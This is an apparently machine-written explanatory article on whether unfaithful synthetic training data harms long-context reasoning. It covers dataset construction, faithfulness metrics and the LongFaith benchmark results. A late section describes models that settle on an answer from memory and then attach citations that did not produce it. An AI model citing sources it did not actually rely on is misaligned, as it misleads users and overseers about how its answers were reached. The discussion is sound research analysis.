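# Does unfaithful synthetic training data harm long-context reasoning in fine-tuned language models?

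## What is faithful long-context training data, and how is it made?

Long-context reasoning means answering a question whose evidence is spread across a long text or a set of documents. Language models learn it partly from examples. Developers collect documents, pair each with a question and a worked answer, and train the model to write similar answers. Another language model usually writes the questions and answers, and some of what it writes has no basis in the documents. Several groups have found that training on such examples can lower a model's scores. It is harder to establish whether the unsupported claims cause the drop.

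### Teacher and student

The teacher is the model that writes the training examples, and the student is the model trained on them. The teacher is often the stronger model, though a model can also write examples for itself. The starting model is the student before this training. It may be a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, or a chat-tuned ("instruct") model, which its developer has already trained to follow requests. Any reported gain or loss depends on which kind it was, since an instruct model already has abilities that poor examples could damage.

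The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer joins the documents and question, x, to the teacher's response, y, and adjusts the student so that each token of y (a word or part of a word) becomes more probable given everything before it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve in Long-context Reasoning*, write the quantity to be minimized as

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

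where n is the number of tokens in the response and the sum runs over all of them. Only response tokens count, as Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *LongAlign*, explain; the student does not practise reproducing the documents. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a token belongs to a true statement. An invented step pulls on the student just as a sound one does, and because the final answer occupies a few tokens at the very end, most of the pull comes from the reasoning.

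Language models write most long-context training examples, mainly because human annotation is slow and expensive. An annotator must read thousands of tokens before even posing a question, as *LongMagpie* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out, and the companies behind open models such as Llama and Qwen publish the weights but not their long-context instruction data. *LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the dominance of model-written data to the difficulty of annotation, and *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) still describes most long-context instruction data as model-written.

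The savings come with a quality problem. In *What are the Essential Factors in Crafting Effective Long Context Multi-Hop Instruction …*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked a large open model, Qwen2-72B, to write questions and answers directly from documents. Human graders judged more than 40% of a sample to be of poor quality. Fewer than 35% of the questions needed more than one piece of evidence.

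### What "faithful" means here

A response is faithful to its documents, or grounded in them, when the documents support what it asserts. Zhang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the share of a response's factual statements that agree with the context. A reasoning chain is the series of written steps that lead from the question and documents to an answer. It is faithful when each step follows from the documents or from earlier steps, and a step that follows from neither is called unsupported.

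Faithfulness to a document is different from truth about the world. If a company's annual report misprints its founding year, a response that repeats the misprint is faithful even though the year is wrong. A response that silently corrects the year from memory is unfaithful. Repeating the error may well be better when someone asks what a contract or a case file contains.

Faithfulness in this sense also differs from process faithfulness, which concerns whether a written chain reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A model can settle on an answer first and then write a justification in which every step is grounded in the documents, but the chain would still misrepresent the computation that produced the answer. Process faithfulness has its own research literature, where "unfaithful" reasoning has a different meaning than it does here.

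### Three faults and a question about Panama

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LongFaith*, gave the best-known account of what goes wrong in synthetic long-context data. They name three faults:

- Misinformation that nobody verified. The teacher writes question and answer, and no rule or person checks the result against a known answer.
- Reasoning without attribution. The chain does not indicate which document each step rests on.
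- Knowledge conflicts. The teacher draws on what it absorbed in its own training, and this may clash with the documents.

*Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced chain-of-citation to remedy missing attribution. This format is ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a document number after each claim. In the paper's example, the question asks for the genre of a band's record label. The first step gives the band's name with a citation to document 8, the second gives the label with a citation to document 17, and the third gives the genre, jazz, with a citation to document 19.

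Yang and colleagues illustrate all three faults with one question, which asks when one country colonized another without naming either. The clues are that the colonized country contains a place called Alanje, and that the colonizer has an All Saints Church in a town known for a bombing by Gaddafi's Libya. The correct answer is 1698.

For the good chain, the teacher received the question, four relevant passages, the correct answer and an instruction to cite. It wrote that Alanje is in Panama (document 10) and that the church is in Lockerbie, Scotland (document 20). The link between Scotland and Panama came from document 14, which describes how the Company of Scotland founded a settlement on the isthmus of Panama in 1698 as part of a venture called the Darien scheme. The connection between Gaddafi's Libya and the Lockerbie bombing came from document 16. The chain ends with the answer, 1698.

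To produce unverified misinformation, the researchers withheld the answer and supplied the full set of documents. This time the teacher placed the church in Scotland, noted that Scotland belongs to the United Kingdom, and from then on looked for a British colonization of Panama. It found the Darien scheme and the year 1698, citing document 14 correctly, and set the date aside because the attempt had failed. It then asserted that "formal" British colonization came later, after Panama separated from Colombia in 1903. That colonization never happened. The chain ends in 1903. (The printed prompt still contains the statement that the teacher has been given the correct answer, though none appears in it. This may be only a slip in the figure.)

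For the knowledge conflict, the teacher model received the question and the answer but no documents. Its reasoning chain placed Alanje in Panama and the bombing in Loughborough, England, in 1986. The chain then reached an impasse because Spain, not the United Kingdom, had colonized Panama. It ended by giving 1698 as the answer, with the justification that the year "aligns with significant historical colonization activities in the Americas."

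This chain reaches the correct answer through worthless reasoning, so a filter that compares final answers would keep it and throw out the 1903 chain. It also shows why faithfulness and truth need separate names. Spain did colonize Panama, but Yang and colleagues count the statement against the chain because the supplied documents do not mention it. The Loughborough claim is both false and unsupported by the documents.

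The chain meant to illustrate missing attribution is a much milder case. The teacher had the passages and the answer but received no instruction to cite. The resulting chain followed the same steps as the good chain and reached 1698. It named its sources with phrases such as "the document on Alanje" instead of numbers. By the definition above, this chain is faithful, though harder for a reader to check. The heading of questionable faithfulness is rather broad because it covers both this chain and invented history.

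Even the good chain is a justification of a known answer, because the teacher was given 1698 before writing it. The chain can be grounded in the documents without showing how a model would find the answer unaided. The student still has to learn from it, although it will see only the question and documents.

### How eight training sets were made

Eight training sets recur in this research. *LongLoRA* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly about more efficient ways to train on long inputs, introduced one of them, LongAlpaca. The others come from papers already discussed above. The sets differ most in what is done to the teacher model's output before the student model trains on it.

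| Training set | Who wrote the answers | Human-verified answers | Selection of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongAlpaca | People and Claude | No | Harmful content removed |
| LongAlign | Claude 2.1 | No | None described |
| LongReward-SFT | GLM-4 | No | None described |
| LongMagpie | A large Qwen2.5 instruct model | No | None; filters cover questions only |
| LongMIT | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | No | Quality score from another model |
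| SeaLong | The student itself | Available, not used | Agreement among 32 attempts |
| MuSiQue-Attribute | ChatGPT | Yes, as a filter | Answer, citations and quotes checked |
| LongFaith | Several models, small and large | Yes, in the prompt | None afterwards |

LongAlpaca contains 9,000 question-answer pairs about technical papers, science fiction and other books, plus 3,000 short pairs from an older dataset called Alpaca. Chen and colleagues do not say who wrote the answers, but Li and colleagues attribute them to people and Claude in a table in the SeaLong paper.

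For LongAlign, Bai and colleagues gathered 10,000 texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens from nine kinds of source, including books, encyclopedias, academic papers and code, and prompted Claude 2.1 to invent a task for each and carry it out. Zhang and colleagues followed the same procedure for LongReward, with GLM-4 as the teacher and 10,000 documents from its pretraining corpus. LongReward itself is a scoring system that rates responses for faithfulness and three other qualities. The researchers applied it to responses sampled from the student after SFT, to build a separate set of preferred and rejected answers. They did not use it to score the answers in LongReward-SFT, despite the dataset's name.

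In LongMagpie, Gao and colleagues give a chat model a document followed by the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The model continues the pattern by writing a question a user might ask, then answers it. The researchers discard questions that don't end in a question mark or that exceed 1,500 characters, but neither rule checks the answers. The source documents are short, averaging about 1,600 tokens, and the researchers lengthen the input by mixing in unrelated documents.

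LongMIT uses a more elaborate process. The teacher writes simple questions about single documents, answers them, and merges related pairs into questions that need several documents. A second model, InternLM2-20B, grades each result from 0 to 10 for logic, complexity and clarity, with a cutoff of 8.5, and also notes whether the question and answer appear in the documents. Human graders rated 94.8% of the finished set as high quality. Yet the prompt for writing answers tells the teacher to reply "based on your own knowledge" if the document holds no answer, which invites the same fault as in the Loughborough chain. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the teacher did so, or how many of those answers the grader caught.

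The remaining three sets draw their questions from MuSiQue, a collection in which people have verified the answers and marked the passages needed to reach each one, called supporting facts. The three sets use this information very differently.

In SeaLong, Li and colleagues have the student model attempt each question 32 times, convert each attempt into a numerical summary of its meaning, and keep the attempt most similar to all the others. They reason that hallucinations tend to differ from one another, while correct chains of reasoning are similar. That is plausible on average, but the method would not filter out a mistake the model makes consistently. The default training set has 2,048 examples.

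To build MuSiQue-Attribute, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write chains with citations and quotations for 5,000 questions, without showing it the answers. They then discarded every chain with a final answer that did not match the human one, a made-up citation or quotation, citations that did not match the supporting facts, repeated citations of the same document, or a quotation too short or too long to be useful. This left 1,358 chains. Wrong answers were the most common defect, with an incidence of 58.44%. The filtering also changed the mix of questions. More than 82% of the remaining ones need only two pieces of evidence, partly because ChatGPT erred more on longer chains.

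LongFaith puts the human information, here the correct answer and the supporting passages, into the teacher's prompt, as in the good Alanje chain. Yang and colleagues argue that this secures faithfulness without costly checking afterwards. They made versions of the dataset with four teachers, from small open models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct up to GPT-4o mini, and in sizes from 1,000 to 8,000 examples. Giving the teacher the answer makes a correct last line very likely but does much less for the steps in between, as the Loughborough chain shows. Those steps depend mainly on the passages and the instruction to cite.

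Yang and colleagues criticize most earlier datasets, including LongMIT and SeaLong, for passing on model output without filtering out incorrect information. This is too harsh on those two, since LongMIT uses a grader and SeaLong uses a vote. However, neither compares the output with an answer known to be right.

Papers published since LongFaith have repeated the complaint. *CGMIS* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states that existing methods yield unverifiable and potentially erroneous samples, and *LongCrafter* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that explicit supervision for faithfulness is still missing. *LongCrafter* counts LongFaith among the data sets with only coarse attribution, and has its own teacher model quote the evidence word for word at each step. Each of these papers introduces a new data set to fix the problem, so its description of competing work deserves some caution.

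### The tests and the scores

The main tests are MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, three public collections of questions. Their questions are "multi-hop", meaning that each requires several facts, or hops, from different passages. The Alanje question is typical. MuSiQue's questions take two to four hops. HotpotQA mixes "bridge" questions, where one fact leads to the next, with comparisons between two things. Yang and colleagues use 500 questions from each collection and give the model 10 or 20 documents per question, most of them distractors.

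LongBench is a broader suite in English and Chinese that also covers tasks such as summarization. Studies of reasoning data usually use five of its English tasks: longer versions of the three multi-hop collections, plus Qasper and MultiFieldQA, where all the evidence is in a single document. Each task has only 150 to 200 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little. Using a Llama tokenizer, Li and colleagues found that average input lengths for the five tasks ranged from about 4,900 to 15,500 tokens. Yang and colleagues give averages of 24,000 to 70,000 tokens for the same tasks, but those figures are almost certainly character counts.

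The source of the training questions matters in every comparison between training sets. MuSiQue-Attribute, SeaLong and LongFaith take theirs from MuSiQue, so a student model trained on any of them has already been trained on the kind of question in the MuSiQue test, unlike one trained on LongAlign, which includes summaries and code.

Three scores compare a response with the reference answer. Exact match (EM) gives a point only if the two are identical. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the fraction of the response's words that appear in the reference and recall is the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the response. Substring exact match (SubEM) gives a point if the reference string occurs anywhere in the response. Yang and colleagues compute EM and F1 only on the text after the words "The answer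 is", and SubEM on the whole response.

The correct answer to one question in their paper is Gabriel Narutowicz, the first president of Poland. If a response ends with "The answer is President Gabriel Narutowicz", EM is 0 because of the extra word. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8, and SubEM is 1. The actual response from a student model trained on SeaLong discussed Hungary, then Poland, mentioned Narutowicz, went back to Hungary and ended with "The answer is János Áder." EM and F1 are both 0 for this response, but SubEM is still 1 because the correct name appears in it.

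SubEM therefore favors students that mention many candidate answers. EM and F1 have the opposite weakness, since a student that gives the correct answer but never learned to write "The answer is" can score close to zero. Papers such as LongAlign, LongReward and LongMIT avoid both problems by having a strong model judge the responses, but their scores cannot be compared with SubEM, EM or F1 scores.

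None of the three scores measures the reasoning. On the same question, a student model trained on LongFaith answered Gabriel Narutowicz and earned full marks on all three. Its reasoning chain cites a document for the claim that many of the expelled French Jews in the question settled in Alsace, in areas the chain places in Germany. The next step states, without a citation, that they moved to Poland.

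## How is the faithfulness of a generated reasoning chain checked?

Answer scores don't measure whether the reasoning holds, so checking it requires examining the chain itself. The check that needs the least computation is a string comparison, while the most detailed one needs about a hundred language model calls per training example.

### Matching the answer, or other attempts

A developer with human-verified answers can compare them with each chain's final answer and discard the chains that don't match. This costs almost nothing and removes a lot of bad text, because a wrong final answer was the most common defect in the chains that ChatGPT wrote for MuSiQue-Attribute. But it keeps chains that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as the Loughborough chain does.

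The comparison also discards some sound reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe a student that correctly worked out that the directors of two films came from the same country, but wrote "The answer is India" when the reference answer was "yes".

The matching rule also affects which chains a filter keeps. The Alanje chain that ends in 1903 mentions the correct year, 1698, before giving the wrong one, so a filter that used SubEM would keep it, but one that used exact match would reject it.

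When nobody has verified an answer, the developer can compare a model's attempts with one another. SeaLong does this with 32 attempts per question and keeps the one closest in meaning to the rest. Whether this works depends on how much the wrong attempts agree with each other. Suppose 12 of 32 attempts at the Alanje question end in the correct year, 1698. If the other 20 give many different years, the correct attempts form the largest cluster and SeaLong probably keeps one of them. But if 16 of those 20 make the same natural mistake of looking for a British colonization of Panama, because Scotland is part of the United Kingdom, SeaLong keeps one of those instead.

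All 32 attempts come from the same model, so they could plausibly share a misreading like this. SeaLong also compares whole responses, and two chains that differ in one invented date can still be very close in meaning.

### Which documents does the chain cite?

Attribution F1 compares the documents a chain cites with the supporting passages that people have marked in a dataset such as MuSiQue. A program extracts the cited document numbers from the chain. Precision is the share of cited documents that people marked, and recall is the share of marked documents that the chain cites. F1 combines the two with the same formula as for answers.

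The Alanje question has four supporting documents, numbered 10, 14, 16 and 20. The good chain cites all four and nothing else, so its F1 score is 1. The 1903 chain cites only 10 and 14. Both are supporting documents, so precision is 1, but the chain omits the other two, so recall is 0.5. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67.

That score is fairly high for a chain with a wrong answer and an invented decisive step. The chain correctly places the church in Lockerbie, as document 20 reports, and loses recall there only because it omits the document number. Adding [16] and [20] to the existing sentences would raise the score to 1 without changing the reasoning.

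| Alanje chain | Exact match | SubEM | Attribution F1 | Do the documents support the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good chain, with citations | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Chain ending in 1903 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | No |
| Chain without citation numbers | 1 | 1 | 0 | Almost entirely |
| Loughborough chain | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The chain without citation numbers gets the same marks as the Loughborough chain, although its only slip is saying that the Scottish Parliament, rather than the Company of Scotland, founded the settlement in Panama.

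The Narutowicz chain from the student trained on LongFaith reaches a correct answer but includes an unsupported step. It cites document 19 as placing the refugees in Alsace, and cites nothing that takes them to Poland. Attribution F1 cannot detect this kind of gap because it depends only on which document numbers appear, not on which sentences they follow.

Yang and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between attribution F1 and exact match on MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. Each point in their plots represents a student trained on 1,000 to 8,000 LongFaith examples, using either SFT or preference optimization, which teaches the model to favor one response in a pair over the other. Four training-set sizes and two methods give eight students per collection, and better training could easily raise both scores. I think the correlation supports using attribution F1 as a rough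 gauge of a student's skill, but it is weak evidence about any single chain.

### Does the cited passage support the sentence?

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) scores whether a citation points to the right document separately from whether that document supports the claim. Document F1 measures whether citations point to marked documents. A judge model then rates support for each pair of claim and citation from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 count as full support and 3 as partial.

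An older and cheaper way to test support is entailment. A model trained for natural language inference (NLI) takes two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE on this idea. It has two citation scores:

- Citation recall is computed for each sentence. It is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0.
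- Citation precision is computed for each citation. It is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is relevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence alone and the other cited passages entail it without help.

The 1903 chain scores much lower on this measure than on attribution F1. It has five sentences, counting "The answer is 1903." An entailment model would probably accept only the sentence about the Darien scheme. The sentence about British colonization of Panama cites a passage about Alanje's location, and the other three cite nothing. Recall would then be 1/5, or 0.2.

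However, this scheme works poorly for reasoning chains. The good chain ends by combining its earlier findings to conclude that Scotland colonized Panama in 1698. That sentence follows from the steps above it but has no citation, so its recall is 0, the same as for an invented claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, lists related limits of entailment metrics, including that they assume each cited sentence makes a single factual claim and that they cannot assess uncited claims.

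Long evidence can also be a problem. ALCE uses 100-word passages, and *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case in which the joined passages exceed the entailment model's input limit, so the model may lose part of the evidence. In another case, one citation supports a whole sentence and a second supports half of it. ALCE treats the second as redundant, although a reader might find it useful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE's precision score overlooks partial support.

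In tests on ALCE, a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying out the top search result, or just its first two sentences, and citing it. Only ALCE's other measures expose this copying, since the full copy is unnaturally long and the short one leaves out too much of the answer. A developer who selected training chains by citation scores alone would favor copying over reasoning.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) designed *CiteEval* to fix several of these faults. Their evaluator receives the question, the whole response and all the retrieved passages, including the uncited ones. It first classifies each sentence by its source: the passages, the user's question, earlier sentences in the response, or the model's own memory. It then rates citations only for sentences that come from the passages. The closing step of the good Alanje chain would therefore avoid the penalty.

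To compare metrics, the researchers had people rate citations in 1,200 responses on a scale of 1 to 5, and held back 1,000 of these for testing. The entailment-based recall score correlated at 0.409 with the human ratings of individual sentences, while the new metric, which runs on GPT-4o, correlated at 0.731. For whole responses, the correlations were 0.223 and 0.668.

Those are large improvements, but they were measured on answers to search-style questions with ten short passages each, not on multi-hop chains over long documents. CiteEval also exempts any sentence that comes entirely from the model's memory, because no passage could be cited for it. This exemption is wrong for checking training data. In the Loughborough chain, it would excuse the claim that Spain colonized Panama, which such a check should catch.

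### Scoring by a judge model

A general-purpose language model can also rate a whole response against written criteria. LongReward scores helpfulness, logicality, faithfulness and completeness from 0 to 10. Yuan and colleagues adopted the same four qualities for LongCrafter but scored them from 0 to 4. Such a judge doesn't need marked passages or a verified answer, and it can assess summaries and other tasks where string matching is useless.

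They checked the judge's scores against human ratings fairly carefully. They took 100 examples from each of five training sets and had five experts score all 500. The experts agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87 for response quality (1 would be perfect agreement). Their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the judge's.

The 0.74 correlation is for overall response quality, so it does not show how well the judge detects unfaithfulness. The five training sets also differ widely in faithfulness, with LongCrafter's own responses averaging 3.94 and the weakest set 1.59. With gaps that large, a judge can achieve a good correlation and still be much less reliable at choosing between two responses from the same set, which is what a filter has to do.

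Judges also tend to be lenient. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge model with 15 researchers on 80 claims from long, cited answers. They agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. If that share applies to the verdicts on claims, the judge accepted about a quarter of all the claims when the researchers did not. The disagreements were partly due to unclear writing, since agreement rose to 75% and 81% after excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

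The judge must also have the documents. Without them, it can assess only whether a chain is plausible, and it has to rely on its own memory to do so. Yang and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues' LongReward gives a scoring model the question and response without the long context. This objection is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' definition of faithfulness as agreement with the context.

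Even a good judge returns only a score. A score of 2 out of 4 does not show which step is faulty, so a person who disagrees with it has nothing specific to dispute.

### LongForge's reasoning graph

Chen and colleagues designed LongForge's analyzer to locate the fault. It takes a finished example, consisting of a document, a question and an answer, and reconstructs the answer as a graph with these parts:

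- Evidence spans are runs of sentences copied word for word from the document.
- Assertions are the sentences of the answer.
- A step joins one or more inputs, which may be evidence spans or earlier assertions, to the single assertion they are meant to support.
- Information points are the separate things the question asks for.

An assertion is isolated if no step leads to it, meaning the analyzer found nothing in the document from which to derive it. A terminal assertion directly answers the question.

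The construction alternates between ordinary code and a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Code cuts the document into chunks of at most 1,200 characters, numbers the sentences, and splits the answer into assertions. The model lists the information points from the question alone, so the answer cannot influence which points are listed. It then searches every chunk and returns the numbers of sentences that may be relevant. Code copies out the corresponding text, so the model cannot invent evidence. Searching every chunk makes the method computationally intensive.

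Next the model links evidence and assertions into steps. Code checks that each assertion is either isolated or the output of exactly one step, that the graph has no loops, and that a path leads from evidence to every terminal assertion. If the graph fails, the model gets the reasons and tries again, up to three times. Finally the model judges, one step at a time, whether the inputs support the output. Code computes four measures from these local judgments:

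breadth B = number of evidence spans

depth P = number of steps on the longest path from evidence to a terminal assertion

correctness R = (1/|S|) × Σ σ(s)

completeness C = (1/L) × Σ cov(q)

Here |S| is the number of steps, and σ(s) is 1 if the inputs of step s support its output and 0 otherwise. L is the number of information points, and cov(q) is 1 if some non-isolated assertion answers point q and 0 otherwise.

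A chain can look deep because it repeats itself, so the analyzer merges paraphrases before counting depth. If more than 85% of an assertion's content words appear in its evidence, code treats the assertion as a restatement of that evidence. The model identifies assertions that only reword earlier ones. In a survey of 6,834 examples from seven training sets, 486 had a depth of at least 3 before merging and a depth of 1 afterwards. The good Alanje chain would also shrink, since most of its six numbered steps restate a passage.

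If the model links all five sentences of the 1903 chain into the graph, three of the five steps hold, and correctness is 0.6. The sentences on the church and the Darien scheme follow from passages, and "The answer is 1903" follows from the sentence before it. The sentence on British colonization goes beyond the Alanje passage, and the one about 1903 goes beyond all the passages. Completeness is 1, because the question asks for a year and the chain supplies one. The analyzer never compares that year with a verified answer, so a developer who has verified answers should still check the chain's answer against them.

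Correctness also misses isolated assertions, because it averages over steps and an isolated assertion is not the output of any step. An answer could contain several sentences with no basis in the document and still have a correctness of 1 if all its steps hold. Chen and colleagues track the share of isolated assertions separately, and anyone using correctness as a score for faithfulness needs both measures.

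### How reliable is the analyzer?

Two doctoral students who work on long-context models audited 346 examples from the seven training sets. For each measure, they worked out their own value from the reasoning graph, then rated the analyzer's value as consistent, a minor deviation or a major one. The stricter auditor found no major deviation in 99.71% of examples for breadth, 97.40% for depth, 89.60% for correctness and 97.98% for completeness.

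Correctness has the lowest agreement because it combines many judgments. Agreement on single steps was 0.928, but the median example has six steps. If disagreements were independent, the chance of agreement on all six would be 0.928⁶, or about 0.64. In practice, disagreements probably cluster in difficult examples, so the share of six-step chains with full agreement would be higher.

Chen and colleagues allow for this when they use the analyzer to select data. A chain with six or more steps needs a correctness of only 0.75, so it can pass with one failed step. For three to five steps the threshold is 0.85, which means every step must pass, because even one failure in five lowers correctness to 0.8.

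The agreement rate of 0.928 also looks less impressive given that the analyzer marked 23.3% of steps in the seven sets as unsupported. A checker that approved every step would agree with the analyzer about 77% of the time. The agreement rate alone also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. If all the disagreements with the auditors were false alarms, they would make up nearly a third of the flagged steps (7.2 out of 23.3).

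Checking faithfulness is difficult partly because deciding how much a reader may infer from a passage takes some judgment. On the three-level scale, the two expert auditors gave the same rating for at least 95% of examples on breadth, depth and completeness, but for only 67.1% on correctness. They disagreed mainly about whether particular steps had support, and a checker cannot match both auditors on an example where their ratings differ.

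The audit has two further limits. The auditors worked from the analyzer's own graph, so they could easily overlook evidence that it had missed in a long document. They also examined only the seven existing training sets, not LongForge's own data, which comes from the same DeepSeek model that runs the analyzer. A model may rate reasoning that resembles its own more leniently. The analyzer is still the most informative tool available for comparing existing training sets, because anyone who doubts a result can look up the step behind it.

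### Training without the documents

In *Generalizing From Short to Long*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a control that tests a whole training set at once. They train one copy of a model on the full examples and another on the same questions and answers with the documents removed. If both copies do equally well on long-context tests, the data does not teach a model to use the documents.

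They applied the control to two kinds of data, starting from a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. In the usual kind, GPT-4o mini read a document and wrote a question and answer about it. Including the documents in training brought no further improvement. In the other kind, which they call context synthesis, the researchers took questions and answers from human-annotated datasets and had GPT-4o mini write a background text of about 2,000 words to fit each pair. Including these texts in training improved results.

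The control measures whether the student gains anything from the documents, which inspecting individual chains cannot show. Failing it does not prove that the answers are unfaithful, because a question about a famous fact can have a grounded answer that the model could also have given from memory. Some steps may also lack support even when the control is passed, since chains that use the documents for three steps and invent the fourth could still teach a student to read the documents. The control also requires two training runs and cannot identify which examples to remove.

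### Did the reasoning produce the answer?

Process faithfulness requires a different kind of test. Comparing a chain with the documents reveals nothing about how the model reached its answer, so researchers change something and observe whether the answer changes too. *LIFT* (2025) measures the influence of a single step like this:

influence of step i = log p(answer | question, chain) − log p(answer | question, chain with step i altered)

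If altering a step cuts the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the step's influence is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the influence is zero, meaning the step did not affect the answer. *RFEval* (2026) inserts contrary reasoning and requires the position taken in the reasoning to be consistent with the answer both before and after the insertion. The insertion must also change either that position or the answer.

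An accurate citation can still fail such a test. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document that agrees and cites it. Its output is identical to that of a model that relied on the document.

To look for this behavior, they took short phrases that Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, had supported with a citation. They appended each phrase, without any context, to a different document and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, but in 57% when it was one the model had considered relevant without citing it. The researchers take this as a sign that the model often settles on an answer first and then matches words to find a citation. The evidence is suggestive,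 but it comes from one model, and citing a relevant document that now contains the phrase can be reasonable. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same failure in law, where a model cites a real and accurate authority that its verdict does not depend on.

The good Alanje chain would very likely fail an intervention of this kind, even though it passes every grounding check, from exact match to support for each step. Its teacher's prompt included the answer and an instruction to end with it, so changing the date in the step about the Darien scheme would probably not change the 1698 in the last line.

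This failure is less damaging for training data than it first appears, because the student never has access to the teacher's computation and can still learn where to look for evidence from a grounded justification of a known answer. Testing whether the student then relies on the passages it cites requires an intervention on the student itself.

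## Has fine-tuning on synthetic data left models worse than before?

Fine-tuning on synthetic data has left models worse on at least some tests. In the best-known case, the main LongFaith experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on seven different training sets. On MuSiQue, five of the seven resulting models scored below the starting model on both F1 and SubEM, and the largest loss was 45 points. Several things besides unfaithful reasoning could have caused these drops.

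### Seven students of one model

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on at most 2,000 examples from each set. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Each update combined 32 examples, so a run on 2,000 examples took only about 63 updates. So little training can easily change how a model lays out its answers, but it is less likely to destroy much of what the model knows.

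These are the results on the 500 MuSiQue questions. The starting model's scores come from prompting it to reason with citations.

| Training set | F1 | SubEM | Average response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.8 | 64.2 | Not reported |
| LongAlpaca | 21.6 | 50.2 | 366 |
| LongAlign | 24.8 | 48.4 | 494 |
| LongReward-SFT | 6.2 | 48.4 | 285 |
| LongMIT | 4.9 | 33.0 | 138 |
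| MuSiQue-Attribute | 13.9 | 19.2 | 100 |
| SeaLong | 31.3 | 64.6 | 1,092 |
| LongFaith | 56.8 | 62.8 | 820 |

The large drops are too big to be explained by the choice of questions. With 500 questions, a SubEM of 64.2 has a standard error of about two points, and these drops are 14 points or more. SeaLong and LongFaith score about the same as the starting model. However, the researchers report only one score per student, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

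The size of the drops also depends on the prompt used for the baseline. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the starting model scored 15.9 on F1 and 56.8 on SubEM. Compared with those scores, LongAlpaca and LongAlign raised F1, and their SubEM losses were smaller, at between six and nine points.

### Which drops recur on the other tests?

The other seven tests are 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and the five English LongBench tasks. Only the students trained on LongMIT and MuSiQue-Attribute had lower SubEM than the starting model on every test. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, the starting model scored 86.2, the LongMIT student 58.0 and the MuSiQue-Attribute student 49.6.

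With LongReward-SFT, by contrast, F1 fell on all eight tests, often to nearly zero, but SubEM fell on only six. Excluding MuSiQue, the SubEM losses ranged from 2.4 to 8 points.

Fine-tuning on LongAlign lowered F1 only on MuSiQue, by one point, and raised it on the other seven tests. On HotpotQA, F1 rose from 32.7 to 51.0. LongAlpaca's results were mixed, with losses on five tests by either score. (Its two HotpotQA scores match the starting model's to the decimal, which may be a copying error.) SeaLong and LongFaith raised F1 on all eight tests, and neither lowered SubEM by more than 1.4 points on any of them.

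Fine-tuning on LongAlpaca, LongAlign and LongReward-SFT lowered the model's SubEM on the standard version of MuSiQue by 14 to 16 points. On LongBench's version, which has much longer contexts, the model scored 41.0 before fine-tuning and 48.5, 40.0 and 43.0, respectively, after it. If the training had damaged the model's ability to combine facts across a long text, the loss should have been at least as large on the longer version.

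### Does the ranking follow faithfulness?

Yang and colleagues take the drops as proof that training data of doubtful faithfulness damages long-context reasoning. But they inferred the faithfulness of the rival datasets from how each was made, without measuring it, and the scores do not closely match the inferred order of faithfulness.

Of the six rival datasets, MuSiQue-Attribute went through the strictest checks, and its student model has the lowest SubEM. SeaLong selected answers by agreement among attempts, without checking them against a verified answer, and its student has the highest SubEM and the second-highest F1. LongAlign and LongReward-SFT used the same unfiltered procedure with different teachers. Their students both score 48.4 on SubEM, but one has four times the F1 of the other.

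The sets also differ in ways unrelated to faithfulness. LongFaith's questions and the main test's both come from MuSiQue, and half of LongFaith's need four hops. The researchers also took the first 2,000 examples of each rival set instead of a random sample. For LongMIT, that is about 3% of the data, which may not be representative if the file is sorted in any way.

An experiment like this can show that one training set is better than another for a given test. Showing that faithfulness is the reason would require keeping the questions and documents the same and changing only the reasoning, as a separate ablation in the same paper does.

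### The missing phrase

Because F1 ignores everything before the words "The answer is", a student that leaves them out can seem unable to reason.

The LongReward-SFT student shows the effect most clearly. On the single-document task MultiFieldQA, its SubEM was 34.0, slightly above the starting model's 32.7, but its F1 on the same responses was 0.5. It could still find the answers but almost certainly wasn't presenting them in the required form, which nothing in LongReward-SFT would have taught it to do. Yang and colleagues added SubEM because they recognized this problem.

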